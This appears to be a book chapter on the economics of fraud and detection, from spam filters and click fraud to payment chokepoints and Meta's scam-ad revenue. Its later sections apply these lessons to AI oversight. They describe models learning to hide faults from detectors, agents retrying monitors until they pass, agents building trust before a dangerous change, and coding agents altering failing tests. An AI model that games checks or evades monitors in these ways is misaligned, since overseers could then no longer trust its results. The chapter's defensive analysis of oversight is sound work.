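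Suppose each innocent-looking word a spammer adds takes 1 unit of effort and lowers the message's spam score by half a point, and delivery is worth 20 units of effort. The spammer will add the 12 words needed to get a message 6 points above the filter's threshold delivered, but not the 30 needed for a message 15 points above it, because that takes more effort than delivery is worth.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a standard spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. It missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

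The researchers then built a filter designed to account for these tricks. For each message, it estimated how likely it was that a spammer had produced it by altering a different text with the least effort. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

These results are optimistic, because the simulated spammer was still trying to fool the old filter, and each side knew the other's costs. In a longer version of the game, the spammer studied the current filter's decisions before each round. The new type of filter did better than the standard one in every round, but the game never stabilized. When the spammer used innocent words heavily, the filter began to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter began to treat them as innocent again.

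### Setting a higher bar

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, only the spammer changes anything. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who publishes a rule and expects everyone to respond to it, including people who deserve to pass. In its example, a school knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admitted children by counting books, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

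Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs $5, and a place is worth $300 to any family. A family will then buy up to 60 books to get in. If the school requires 100 books, families with only 41 will buy the rest. If it requires 160, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth buying enough. The best cutoff is:

the cutoff without gaming + G/k

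G is the gain from passing, as in the profit condition, and k is the cost of faking one more unit of whatever the rule measures.

The higher cutoff selects the right families but makes many of them waste money. A family with 110 books has to spend $250 on 50 more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same problem, in which people who are fully qualified and easy to identify as such must make an extra effort because others might cheat.

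The method also works only if faking is expensive. If books cost 5 cents each, the school would have to require 6,100 of them. If some families could borrow a thousand books for a day, no single cutoff would work. Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are as simple as in the book example. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can get very close to the best rule for every kind of cost.

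They also tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily write a longer review but would lose money by removing a web link or phone number. In simulations, a rule based on these assumptions beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions were partly wrong.

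### Fifty tries at a 95% check

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still keep trying. Suppose a check stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of passing at least once in 50 tries is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

To reduce that chance to 5%, the check would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once, and small variations may all fail for the same reason. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve with every try, as the attacker model in GEO-BENCH did when it could test its product descriptions on the ranking program.

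Limiting retries makes each success more expensive for the attacker, though it does little if accounts are free. Suppose a fake account costs $2 and each message has a 5% chance of getting through. If the site closes an account after five failed attempts, the attacker needs 4.4 accounts on average to get one message through, at a cost of about $9. If the site closes accounts after one failure, the attacker needs 20 accounts on average, which cost $40.

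A strict limit also blocks honest users. If the check wrongly stops 1% of honest messages, someone who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one failure and about a 0.3% chance of five or more. In this example, a five-failure limit protects nearly all honest users, but an attack costs less than a quarter of what it would under a one-failure limit.

If an AI agent can resubmit work to a monitor without penalty until the work passes, the overseer should keep the rejected versions, because passing on the fiftieth attempt is much weaker evidence of good work than passing on the first.

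### How Facebook responded to attacks

By March 2011, Facebook was running 25 billion checks a day for spam, stolen accounts and other abuse. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a repeating cycle in which an attack starts, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response works for a while, and the attackers notice and change their method. Facebook tried to shorten the time an attack could run freely and to lengthen the time attackers needed to recover.

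Speed could matter more than accuracy because attacks grew quickly. In one phishing attack, criminals tricked users into revealing their passwords, then used the stolen accounts to send more phishing messages. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour, after the number of messages per hour had grown rapidly. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false alarm rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

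They also advise building detectors on the signals that are hardest for attackers to change, even if other signals are more accurate at first. Facebook could easily filter early phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, until attackers disguised the text with punctuation and images. Facebook then relied more on users' spam reports and on the network addresses the messages came from, so attackers had to use hijacked computers and relays around the world. That was harder than adding punctuation, but still possible, since 3ve had 1.7 million infected computers.

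Attackers who can see that they have been blocked know to try something else, so Facebook sometimes hid its blocks. A suspected phisher could still see the messages the account had sent, but the intended victims could not. An attacker can discover a hidden block by sending a test message to a second account, but that takes more work than reading an error notice.

Delaying a block leaves victims exposed, much as Amazon's late deletions left fake reviews up long enough for sellers to profit. Hiding the block instead protects victims immediately, but honest users who are blocked by mistake can't appeal a block they don't know about.

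Facebook also needed to know whether its detectors still worked after attackers adapted. To check, it sometimes left a small group of users unprotected and compared them with everyone else. For example, if a detector labeled certain friend requests unwanted, Facebook could let some of them through and see how many the recipients rejected. This measures accuracy on current behavior, but it exposes some people to abuse that Facebook could have stopped.

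Stein and his colleagues worked at Facebook and believed the system had made the site safer. They don't report how much abuse any of these methods prevented, so their account is better evidence of how attackers behaved than of how well the defenses worked.

### Secret rules

Many companies rely on keeping their rules secret to make adaptation harder. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

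*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, presents efficient ways to learn enough about certain filters to get past them, and demonstrates them on spam data. A simple version of the idea requires little access to the filter. Suppose a blocked message and an accepted one differ by 1,000 words. The attacker tests a message halfway between them, keeps the half of the gap where the verdict changes, and repeats. After about ten tests, the attacker has two messages that differ by one word and get different verdicts.

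Ad networks have kept their click fraud rules secret for fear of this kind of probing. The dissertation *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks* tested whether this secrecy worked. It ran trial attacks that imitated twenty patterns typical of fraudulent clicks, all of which a network could easily detect. None of the networks stopped all twenty, and the results revealed some of their filtering rules. The study also found seven real attacks that major networks were not catching.

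Secrecy therefore did not keep a determined researcher out, and it prevented advertisers from learning how weak the filters were. The study does not show how much more fraud there would have been if the networks had published their rules. The dissertation recommends checks based on features of fraud that fraudsters can't easily change, so the checks would still work if the rules leaked.

Secrecy can also cause mistakes about honest people. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this loss of accuracy the "price of opacity". Suppose the school in the earlier example requires 160 books but keeps the number secret, and parents guess 140. A family with 110 books buys 30 more and still fails, even though it is one of the families the school wants. If parents guess 180, the same family gives up, because 70 books cost more than a place is worth. Had the school published the cutoff, the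 family would have bought 50 books and been admitted.

### Google's spam scores in court

The most prominent recent dispute about secrecy arose from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered Google to share some data about the pages in its search index with qualified competitors, including each page's address, when Google first saw and last visited it, and its spam score. The court reasoned that spam scores would help rivals avoid wasting effort on worthless pages.

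The court limited the disclosure to a single snapshot for each competitor. It also refused to make Google share its measures of page quality and popularity. It found that the quality measures came mostly from sources other than user data, and that the government had not shown how much popularity depended on user data. Google had argued that competitors could use these measures to reverse-engineer its ranking signals, but the court did not need to decide this.

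Google appealed. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, said in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). She warned that if the scores leaked from a competitor, spammers could look up which legitimate sites Google considered low risk, then buy or hack those sites and fill them with spam.

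The danger Reid describes is plausible, though Google also has an obvious interest in keeping the data from its rivals. Spammers already take over sites with good reputations, and a list of scores would help them choose which ones to target. A large leaked list could also let them train a program to predict Google's scores. They could then test pages on that program as often as they liked, without Google seeing the failures. The program would become less useful as Google changed its detector, which is one advantage of sharing only one snapshot of the scores.

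No one yet knows how much harm disclosure would do. In May 2026, the judge refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The judge wrote that neither the court nor the parties had a "concrete point of reference" for the possible harms. The Justice Department and Google have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

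### Keeping some checks out of training

An AI model trained against a detector may learn to hide a fault instead of losing it. The detector's results improve either way, so the developer can't tell from them which has happened.

As a safeguard, developers can keep a second check out of training and use it only to test the result. Suppose two checks for the same fault each flag 20% of a model's runs, and the developer trains the model to avoid flags from one of them. If both rates then fall to 1%, the fault has probably become rarer. If the training check flags 1% but the reserved check still flags 18%, the model has mostly learned to get past the training check.

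This works only if the checks can fail in different ways, so the reserved check, like an extra monitor, should rely on different evidence from the others. Even then, the model may detect the test and behave differently, as a cloaking website does.

A reserved check also becomes less reliable with use. Suppose a version of the model that still has the fault has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer makes 50 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again about 92%. Choosing the version that passes selects for models that can fool the check, even if the developer has no wish to cheat and never trains on the check directly. The developer should therefore record how many versions failed before one passed, and keep another check that was not used to choose the version.

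The developer faces the hardest decision when the reserved check finds a fault. Training the model to pass that check is the quickest response, but the check would then no longer be independent. The developer can instead look for the cause, such as a flawed test that rewarded cheating, fix it and train again. This is slower, and the developer may not find the cause. If the fault is dangerous, it may be better not to release the model than to train it to pass the last independent check.

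## Making manipulation unprofitable

A detector that misses some fraud can still make fraud unprofitable if getting caught costs the fraudster enough. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents (c) and earns $10 if it works (G). By the profit condition, p > (c + L)/(G + L), fraud with no penalty (L = 0) is profitable if more than 1% of attempts pass. If getting caught costs the fraudster $20, more than 67% must pass. A check that stops only half of attempts is then enough to make fraud unprofitable, whereas without the penalty even a check that stops 98% is not.

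A penalty works only if someone can collect it. A fraudster who signs up under a false name and abandons the account after getting caught loses only what the account cost. Defenders have therefore also tried to make each attempt more expensive. If each attempt cost $1 instead of 10 cents, 10% would have to go undetected for the fraudster to break even, even without a penalty. Defenders have also tried delaying payment until they have had time to check for fraud.

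### Three banks behind most spam

Fraudsters buy much of what they need from other companies, including web addresses, servers and payment processing. A *chokepoint* is a resource that many fraudsters need and cannot easily replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a chokepoint among businesses that used spam email to sell drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and traced more than a third of them to 45 sales programs. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorized.

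An online card payment goes from the customer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa. Payments for the 76 purchases went to 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. The researchers did not buy from every site, so they assumed that all the sites in one program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all their purchases.

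| Resource | Most used suppliers | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | One company registered almost 40% | Less than $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | One company hosted just over 10% | $5 to $200 per 1,000 hijacked computers |
| Banks | Three handled over 95% | Days or weeks |

The company that registered almost 40% of the addresses is a weaker chokepoint, because a spammer can quickly register a new address elsewhere. Banks are harder to replace. Few accept risky sellers, because a seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller disappears. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw only one new bank.

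### What happened when banks closed the accounts

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, placed 429 successful orders over two years while following 40 programs that sold drugs or pirated software. During that time, companies whose brands the programs were selling began to complain. A software company, for example, would buy a pirated copy of its own product, identify the bank account that received the money and report it to the card network, which could fine the bank. In all but a handful of cases, the reported account went out of use within 30 days.

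Most programs found another bank. After an account with a complaint stopped being used, the researchers' next successful purchase from that program went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% for accounts without complaints. The share of cases in which they could no longer buy anything from the program was about the same, at 21% with complaints and 18% without. Among software sellers, those figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts.

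These figures suggest that complaints mostly forced sellers to switch banks. Switching was itself expensive, because a seller could lose weeks of sales and the money its old bank held as security, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

The better evidence that complaints closed programs comes from the sellers. In November 2011, a large software company began reporting every program that sold its products, and then each new account those programs opened. One program told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the pirated-software programs had closed, but at least two had kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so these programs could keep selling other companies' software.

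Drug sellers faced less systematic complaints and adapted more easily. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010, nearly 90% of the drug purchases carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one. Disguised accounts were riskier for the seller, because many banks closed them as soon as they discovered the false code.

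### How sellers learned to spot test purchases

A brand owner has to complete a purchase to find out which bank a seller uses, so sellers tried to refuse investigators' orders. Fourteen drug programs phoned customers before accepting an order. Some asked for a scan of a driver's license or a prescription, and others blocked cards from particular banks or served only existing customers.

By 2016, specialized payment processors were offering this screening as a service. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes processors that combined ordinary anti-fraud software with blacklists of suspected investigators, which they shared with one another. The processors treated investigators differently from everyone else, as cloaking websites do.

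Screening also turned away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his program began asking for photo identification. Screening makes the results of *Priceless* harder to interpret, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, because some programs that refused the researchers' orders may still have had a bank and had recognized the researchers.

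### Customers who did not switch to Bitcoin

A seller who loses access to card payments can ask for Bitcoin instead, but customers have to be willing to use it. Researchers studied this with "booters", services that carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a fee, flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding.

In 2014, researchers began reporting booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 services that had relied on PayPal. The share that could take PayPal payments on a given day fell from between 70% and 80% before the reports to between 10% and 30% afterward, and seven services closed. Many of the others kept opening new PayPal accounts even though PayPal kept freezing their money, which suggests Bitcoin was a poor substitute.

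Using customer records later leaked from vDOS, a large booter, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017) report in *Booted* that it earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. When PayPal froze its accounts in August 2015, its monthly PayPal income fell by $12,458 and its monthly Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Most PayPal customers left and did not come back. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, likewise found that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

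Monthly revenue fell from a peak of more than $42,000 to just over $20,000, and the number of attacks fell by about 40%. The attack records are incomplete, and some customers may have moved to a rival. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that closing payment accounts reduced attacks as well as revenue.

vDOS remained profitable after losing half its revenue because the service cost very little to run, and it continued until its takedown in September 2016. The drop in revenue depended on customers finding Bitcoin inconvenient. The extra steps would probably not deter an AI agent that buys services for a fraudster.

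### CAPTCHAs as a price

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a distorted word, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Spammers got past CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight services that sold solutions for $1 to $20 per 1,000. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86% to 89% right. The workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as the work moved to countries with lower wages.

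Spammers could therefore still get past a CAPTCHA, but it cost them about a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that a spam message earned about a thousandth of a cent. At that rate, a spammer who paid to get past one CAPTCHA and open an email account had to send about 100 messages to recover the cost, and lost money if the email provider closed the account sooner.

Programs could solve some CAPTCHAs in 2010, but people were usually cheaper. The researchers calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to develop and solved 30% of one type of puzzle would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per 1,000 solved. A website could change its puzzle long before then, and the spammer would have to pay for a new program. The researchers warned that a technological breakthrough could make programs cheaper than people.

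AI models that can interpret many kinds of images remove much of the website's advantage, because a spammer can try the same model on a new kind of puzzle without spending another $10,000.

Cheaper AI also removes the minimum price that wages set for solving puzzles. Someone who solves a puzzle every 14 seconds for 50 cents per 1,000 earns about 13 cents an hour, and few people would work for much less. If an AI solved each puzzle for a thousandth of a cent instead of a tenth, the spammer's email account would pay for itself after one message. The provider could not prevent a profit by closing accounts sooner, because honest users also need to send at least one message. Harder puzzles would not help if people found them harder than AI models did.

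The same applies to any defense that depends on a task taking people a lot of effort. Asking for a written explanation with each application, for example, used to discourage people from sending thousands of them, but a language model can write one in seconds.

Websites can also look for automated behavior instead of giving visitors a puzzle, but Resemble AI's test suggested that bot detectors may miss most AI agents that hide their automation.

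### What a phone number adds

Many sites text new users a code, so a fraudster needs a phone number as well as a solved CAPTCHA. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought phone-verified Google accounts on the black market for $85 to $500 per 1,000. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones.

During the study, the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers had found they could get a free internet phone number by solving a CAPTCHA. They used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, each of which could verify five accounts. Solving one CAPTCHA was enough to verify 25 accounts, so the phone check added almost nothing to the cost.

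In January, Google blocked the numbers that sellers were getting this way and limited other internet numbers to one account each. The price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought more accounts in April, 12% had numbers from the internet phone company sellers had used most, down from 80%. But sellers had found some new internet phone services.

The researchers recommend watching black-market prices for early signs that a defense is failing, because a company can see what fake accounts sell for even when it can't count the ones it has missed. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly track the price of fake endorsements.

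Phone verification is still cheap to buy. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks its daily price for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price was 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). Twelve cents hardly matters to an Amazon seller who has to give away a $15 product for each fake review, but such prices matter more to someone who needs thousands of accounts just to vote or click.

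The University of Cambridge, which runs the index, reports that verification for the US and UK is almost as cheap as for Russia. It costs more in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo identification. AI is unlikely to weaken this defense as much as it weakens puzzles, because a better model does not make SIM cards cheaper. However, identity checks burden honest people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

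### Paying later

Platforms often discover fraud too late. Amazon, for example, deleted fake reviews only after the sellers had profited from them. An ad network that waits 60 days before paying the websites that show its ads can still cancel the payment for false clicks it discovers on day 50.

Banks that served high-risk sellers used a version of this, commonly holding back 10% of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With a 180-day hold, the bank would have about $600,000 at any time from a seller who took in $1 million a month, so it could collect a penalty without having to find the seller.

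Delaying payment doesn't help much if the later check is weak and attempts are cheap. Suppose half of the 10-cent attempts pass the first check, and a second check before payment catches 90% of those. The fraudster then collects $10 from one attempt in 20, or 50 cents per attempt on average, and still makes a profit. The second check would have to catch more than 98% to make the fraudster lose money. If each attempt cost $1, catching just over 80% would be enough.

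A deposit has a stronger effect. If the fraudster had to put down $20 for each attempt and lost it when caught, the first check alone would make the fraud unprofitable, even though it stops only half the attempts.

Honest people lose deposits too, though. When fraud is rare, even a good check flags mostly honest cases, so someone should review each case before keeping a deposit. Delaying payment is gentler, because an owner who flags an honest seller by mistake can still pay in full. But the delay applies to every seller, and a small business may not be able to wait 90 days for its money.

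### Deposits, identities and permissions for AI agents

These measures work on people who want money and can lose it. They will not directly deter an AI agent that cheats because its training rewarded cheating, or one that copies a cheat despite the penalty, as many of Vaid's agents did. Charging the agent's operator could still help by giving the operator a reason to choose a model that cheats less and to check its work.

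The evidence for deposits and delayed payment comes from merchants, so using them for AI agents is a proposal by analogy. A marketplace could hold a deposit from each operator and return it once the agent's work had held up for a few months. If attempts cost almost nothing, the deposit has to be larger than:

G × p/(1−p)

The deposit only has to exceed the gain from cheating if a check catches half of all cheating, but it has to be more than nine times the gain if the check catches 10%. Deposits are therefore much more practical for small, routine jobs than for jobs where an agent could do serious damage that is hard to detect.

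Deposits and bans also require the marketplace to know who operates each agent. As of 2026, some agents identify themselves to websites, but anyone can claim a name, just as fraudsters posed as well-known websites before ads.txt. A verified identity would connect the agent to a person or company that has something to lose. A ban does little to deter an operator who can buy a new identity for 10 cents.

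An identity should also show which model the agent runs on. Otherwise, an operator could build a good record with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one that cheats.

*Staged permissions* give a newcomer little freedom at first and more after a period of good behavior. Google was already doing some of this in 2012. Hearn (2012), who worked there, wrote in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* that the company examined new accounts more closely than established ones. Sellers responded by charging more for "aged accounts", though Hearn said this did not work.

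An AI agent might suggest changes to a program in the first stage, make small changes itself in the second and work on the payment system in the third. As with the influence limiter, an agent could earn trust on harmless changes and then use it to make a dangerous one, so the overseer should still limit the damage the agent can do at each stage. The most an operator could gain by cheating should also be less than the value of the honest work it would lose, to deter dishonest operators.

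The closest equivalent to delayed payment is an approval that the overseer can revoke. Programmers can already undo most code changes because they keep earlier versions, so an overseer could make each approval provisional for a month. But no one can take back a leaked password, and a transfer to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover. The overseer should delay actions like these, for example by holding a large transfer for a day while a person checks it.

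Chokepoints could also help against people who use AI agents for fraud. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer, much as a bank can close a seller's account. But the customer may be able to switch to another company's model within minutes, or download one that nobody can take away. Because access to a model, like a web address, may be easier to replace than a bank account, payment accounts are probably still the better chokepoint.

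## Platforms and auditors with a stake in the result

Deposits, delayed payments and better detectors help only if someone uses them. The platform is usually best placed to use them because it has the records, but it often earns money from the activity it would have to stop. Google charges for each false click it fails to recognize, and Amazon earns a commission on sales that fake reviews bring in. Victims often can't see what they have lost, while the platform loses revenue immediately when it blocks an honest customer by mistake. The platform therefore has a reason to detect less manipulation than the victims would want.

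Suppose a platform would earn $100 from an ad that is 80% likely to be a scam, and the scam would cost its victims $500. Blocking the ad saves the victims $400 on average but costs the platform $100 either way. The platform gains from blocking only if each scam it lets through would cost it more than $125 in fines, refunds or lost customers.

This argument fails if victims notice their losses and leave. Even a platform that wants to stop fraud may also miss it because it is hard to detect.

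### When click fraud pays the search engine

Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, modeled two advertisers bidding for one ad slot, where the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. If both know how many clicks will be false, the fraud costs them nothing. Suppose 1,000 customers click each month, and a month in the slot is worth $1,000 to the runner-up. The runner-up bids $1 per click, so the winner pays $1,000. If fraudsters add 250 clicks, the runner-up bids 80 cents per click, and the winner still pays $1,000.

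Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, made a similar point about click fraud in 2006, describing "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Google soon rejected the idea in a blog post.

Advertisers rarely know how much fraud to expect, and the effect then depends on how closely they compete. Suppose fraudsters add 1,000 clicks in one month out of four, at random. An advertiser can protect itself with a budget that runs out after 1,000 clicks. Under the model's assumptions, the results are:

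| Situation | Runner-up's bid per click | Search engine's average monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Fraud, slot worth $1,000 to both advertisers | $0.75 | $750 |
| Fraud, slot worth $5,000 to the winner and $1,000 to the runner-up | $0.875 | $1,094 |

When the advertisers are equal, the winner sets a limited budget that runs out halfway through a month with fraud. The loser then gets the slot for the rest of the month, and the model assumes it pays nothing. This makes losing the auction less bad, so both advertisers bid less.

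An advertiser who values the slot at $5,000 would rather pay for false clicks than lose half a month's customers, so it sets no limit. In a month with fraud, it pays for 2,000 clicks, and the search engine earns an average of $94 a month more than it would without fraud.

Wilbur and Zhu expected advertisers to compete closely for general search terms and weakly for brand names. A search engine would therefore have a much stronger reason to fight fraud on some searches than on others. Advertisers could not tell how hard it was trying, and even a diligent search engine could not prove its efforts without showing fraudsters how its detector works. The researchers proposed that a neutral auditor inspect the detector in confidence, as outside organizations check newspapers' circulation figures. They doubted that competition between search engines would solve the problem, because an advertiser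 that profits from clicks will probably buy them from every search engine.

The model has only one ad slot and one search engine, and it ignores the possibility that fraud drives advertisers away. It shows that a search engine can profit from fraud, but not that any search engine has allowed fraud for that reason. The evidence that victims can't detect their losses is stronger. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies that Wilbur and Zhu cite, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud and 38% did not know whether they had.

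### Ads shown to bots that announced themselves

Advertisers can also hire verification firms, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), to look for bots. These firms help advertisers avoid bots before bidding on ad space, and look for bot views after the ad has appeared so that advertisers don't have to pay for them.

In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reported that ads for thousands of brands, including the US Navy, had been shown to bots in data centers. The company used records from three harmless bots that collect web pages for purposes such as research and security. One of them identifies itself as a bot and had been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. In the sample, a tool that IAS provides to publishers labeled as human 17% of visits by bots that identified themselves and 77% of visits by bots that did not. Adalytics did not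 estimate how common the problem was or say who was at fault.

DoubleVerify (2025) replied that it had correctly identified the bots in every example it received before publication, and had removed those views from its customers' billable counts. It also disputed a publisher's test in which it had missed 21% of bot visits, because the bots in that test were built to look like people. An expert it quoted called 80% coverage a very good result, since a stricter filter might block real readers. IAS disputed Adalytics' findings too, according to AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*

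An ad can reach a known bot even if the verification firm has done its job. According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), independent accountants audit accredited firms every year. For services that work before the bid, the accountants check that the firm's data on bots is accurate and available to buyers. But the companies that run the ad auctions decide whether to use the data, and the audits cover neither those decisions nor billing. The council also discourages careless blocking before the bid because it can show a bot's operator what the detector catches.

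At the time of the report, the Media Rating Council had not accredited IAS's service for avoiding bots before the bid or the publisher tool that Adalytics tested. It accredited the bot-avoidance service in June 2026, according to its *MRC Accreditation Status Quarterly Update* (2026).

Adalytics also has a stake in the result, because it sells a competing service. DoubleVerify sued it for defamation and false advertising, and in April 2026 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. Adalytics had argued that its report never said DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads shown to bots, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. But the judge gave weight to a passage about invoices that suggested advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots. The judge also found some of DoubleVerify's allegations less than compelling, as Tushnet (2026)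 explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*.

Adalytics' report is therefore good evidence that ads reached bots any buyer could have recognized, but much weaker evidence that DoubleVerify's customers paid for those ads.

### Meta's revenue from scam ads

Advertisers at least pay the platforms and can threaten to leave. The victims of a scam ad are users, who pay the platform nothing.

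In late 2025, Reuters published two investigations based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; both are reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

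Meta banned an advertiser only if its program estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. That threshold would make sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one alone (0.95/0.05). Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more for their ads. This makes each attempt more expensive, as a CAPTCHA does, but Meta keeps the extra money from scammers who still buy ads. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

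In a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million in half a year. The limit included revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. If scams and banned goods still brought in 10.1% of revenue, even a perfect detector could have removed only about 1.5% of that money before reaching the limit. Stone said the figure was not a hard limit. Meta also planned to reduce the share from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would have required much larger cuts than the limit allowed.

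According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. In terms of the profit condition, Meta's expected loss was smaller than its gain. Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, according to one document, but Stone denied that this was company policy.

Meta's handling of advertisers in China is the best evidence that it could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some of its other measures, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.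 But given the team's earlier results, a lack of technical ability is unlikely to explain the later rise.

Meta also says that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. In one lawsuit over scam ads, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company had profited from scam ads and helped create them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*.

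### Whether reputation and refunds are enough

A platform that tolerates fraud may lose customers worth more to it than the fraudulent revenue. Google's finance chief warned in 2005 that click fraud potentially "threatens our business model", and Google paid $90 million the next year to settle a lawsuit over it. Google also helped identify and shut down the 3ve ad fraud network. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, when advertisers compete closely and don't know how much fraud there is, the search engine loses money even if none of them leaves.

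Some publishers refuse the extra revenue from showing ads to bots. The Arena Group, which runs several magazine sites, told Adalytics that it blocks these ads and that doing so has no real long-term cost, because advertisers would stop working with a publisher they could not trust. It shows no ads to about 40% of its traffic, according to AdExchanger.

Refunds are a weaker safeguard because someone must first detect the fraud. Ad buyers told the Wall Street Journal that they rarely ask for refunds because verification firms report so few bots. If those firms miss a bot, their low figures make the buyer less likely to look for it. A refund may not cover the whole loss either. Jay Friedman, who runs an ad agency, told AdExchanger that getting a verification firm's fee back does not pay for the wasted ad space and data.

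Reputation therefore protects victims best when they are paying customers who can measure their losses. It protected Meta's users much less, and outsiders learned what the company knew only when Reuters obtained its documents.

### AI developers that monitor their own models

AI developers often build and run the monitors that look for misconduct by their own models, and report the results. They have less reason than search companies to tolerate manipulation, because a cheating agent is a defective product. A customer who discovers that a coding agent changed a failing test can switch to another company's model.

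But a serious finding can delay a profitable release, and a false alarm may interrupt a paying customer's work. An undetected act may harm someone who is not a customer, or cause damage that nobody traces to the model. For such harm, the developer's position is closer to Meta's.

Developers do publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed how often GPT-5.6 Sol attempted forbidden shortcuts, though in a report on the model's successor, which did much better. Readers can't tell from such reports which tests a developer ran but left out.

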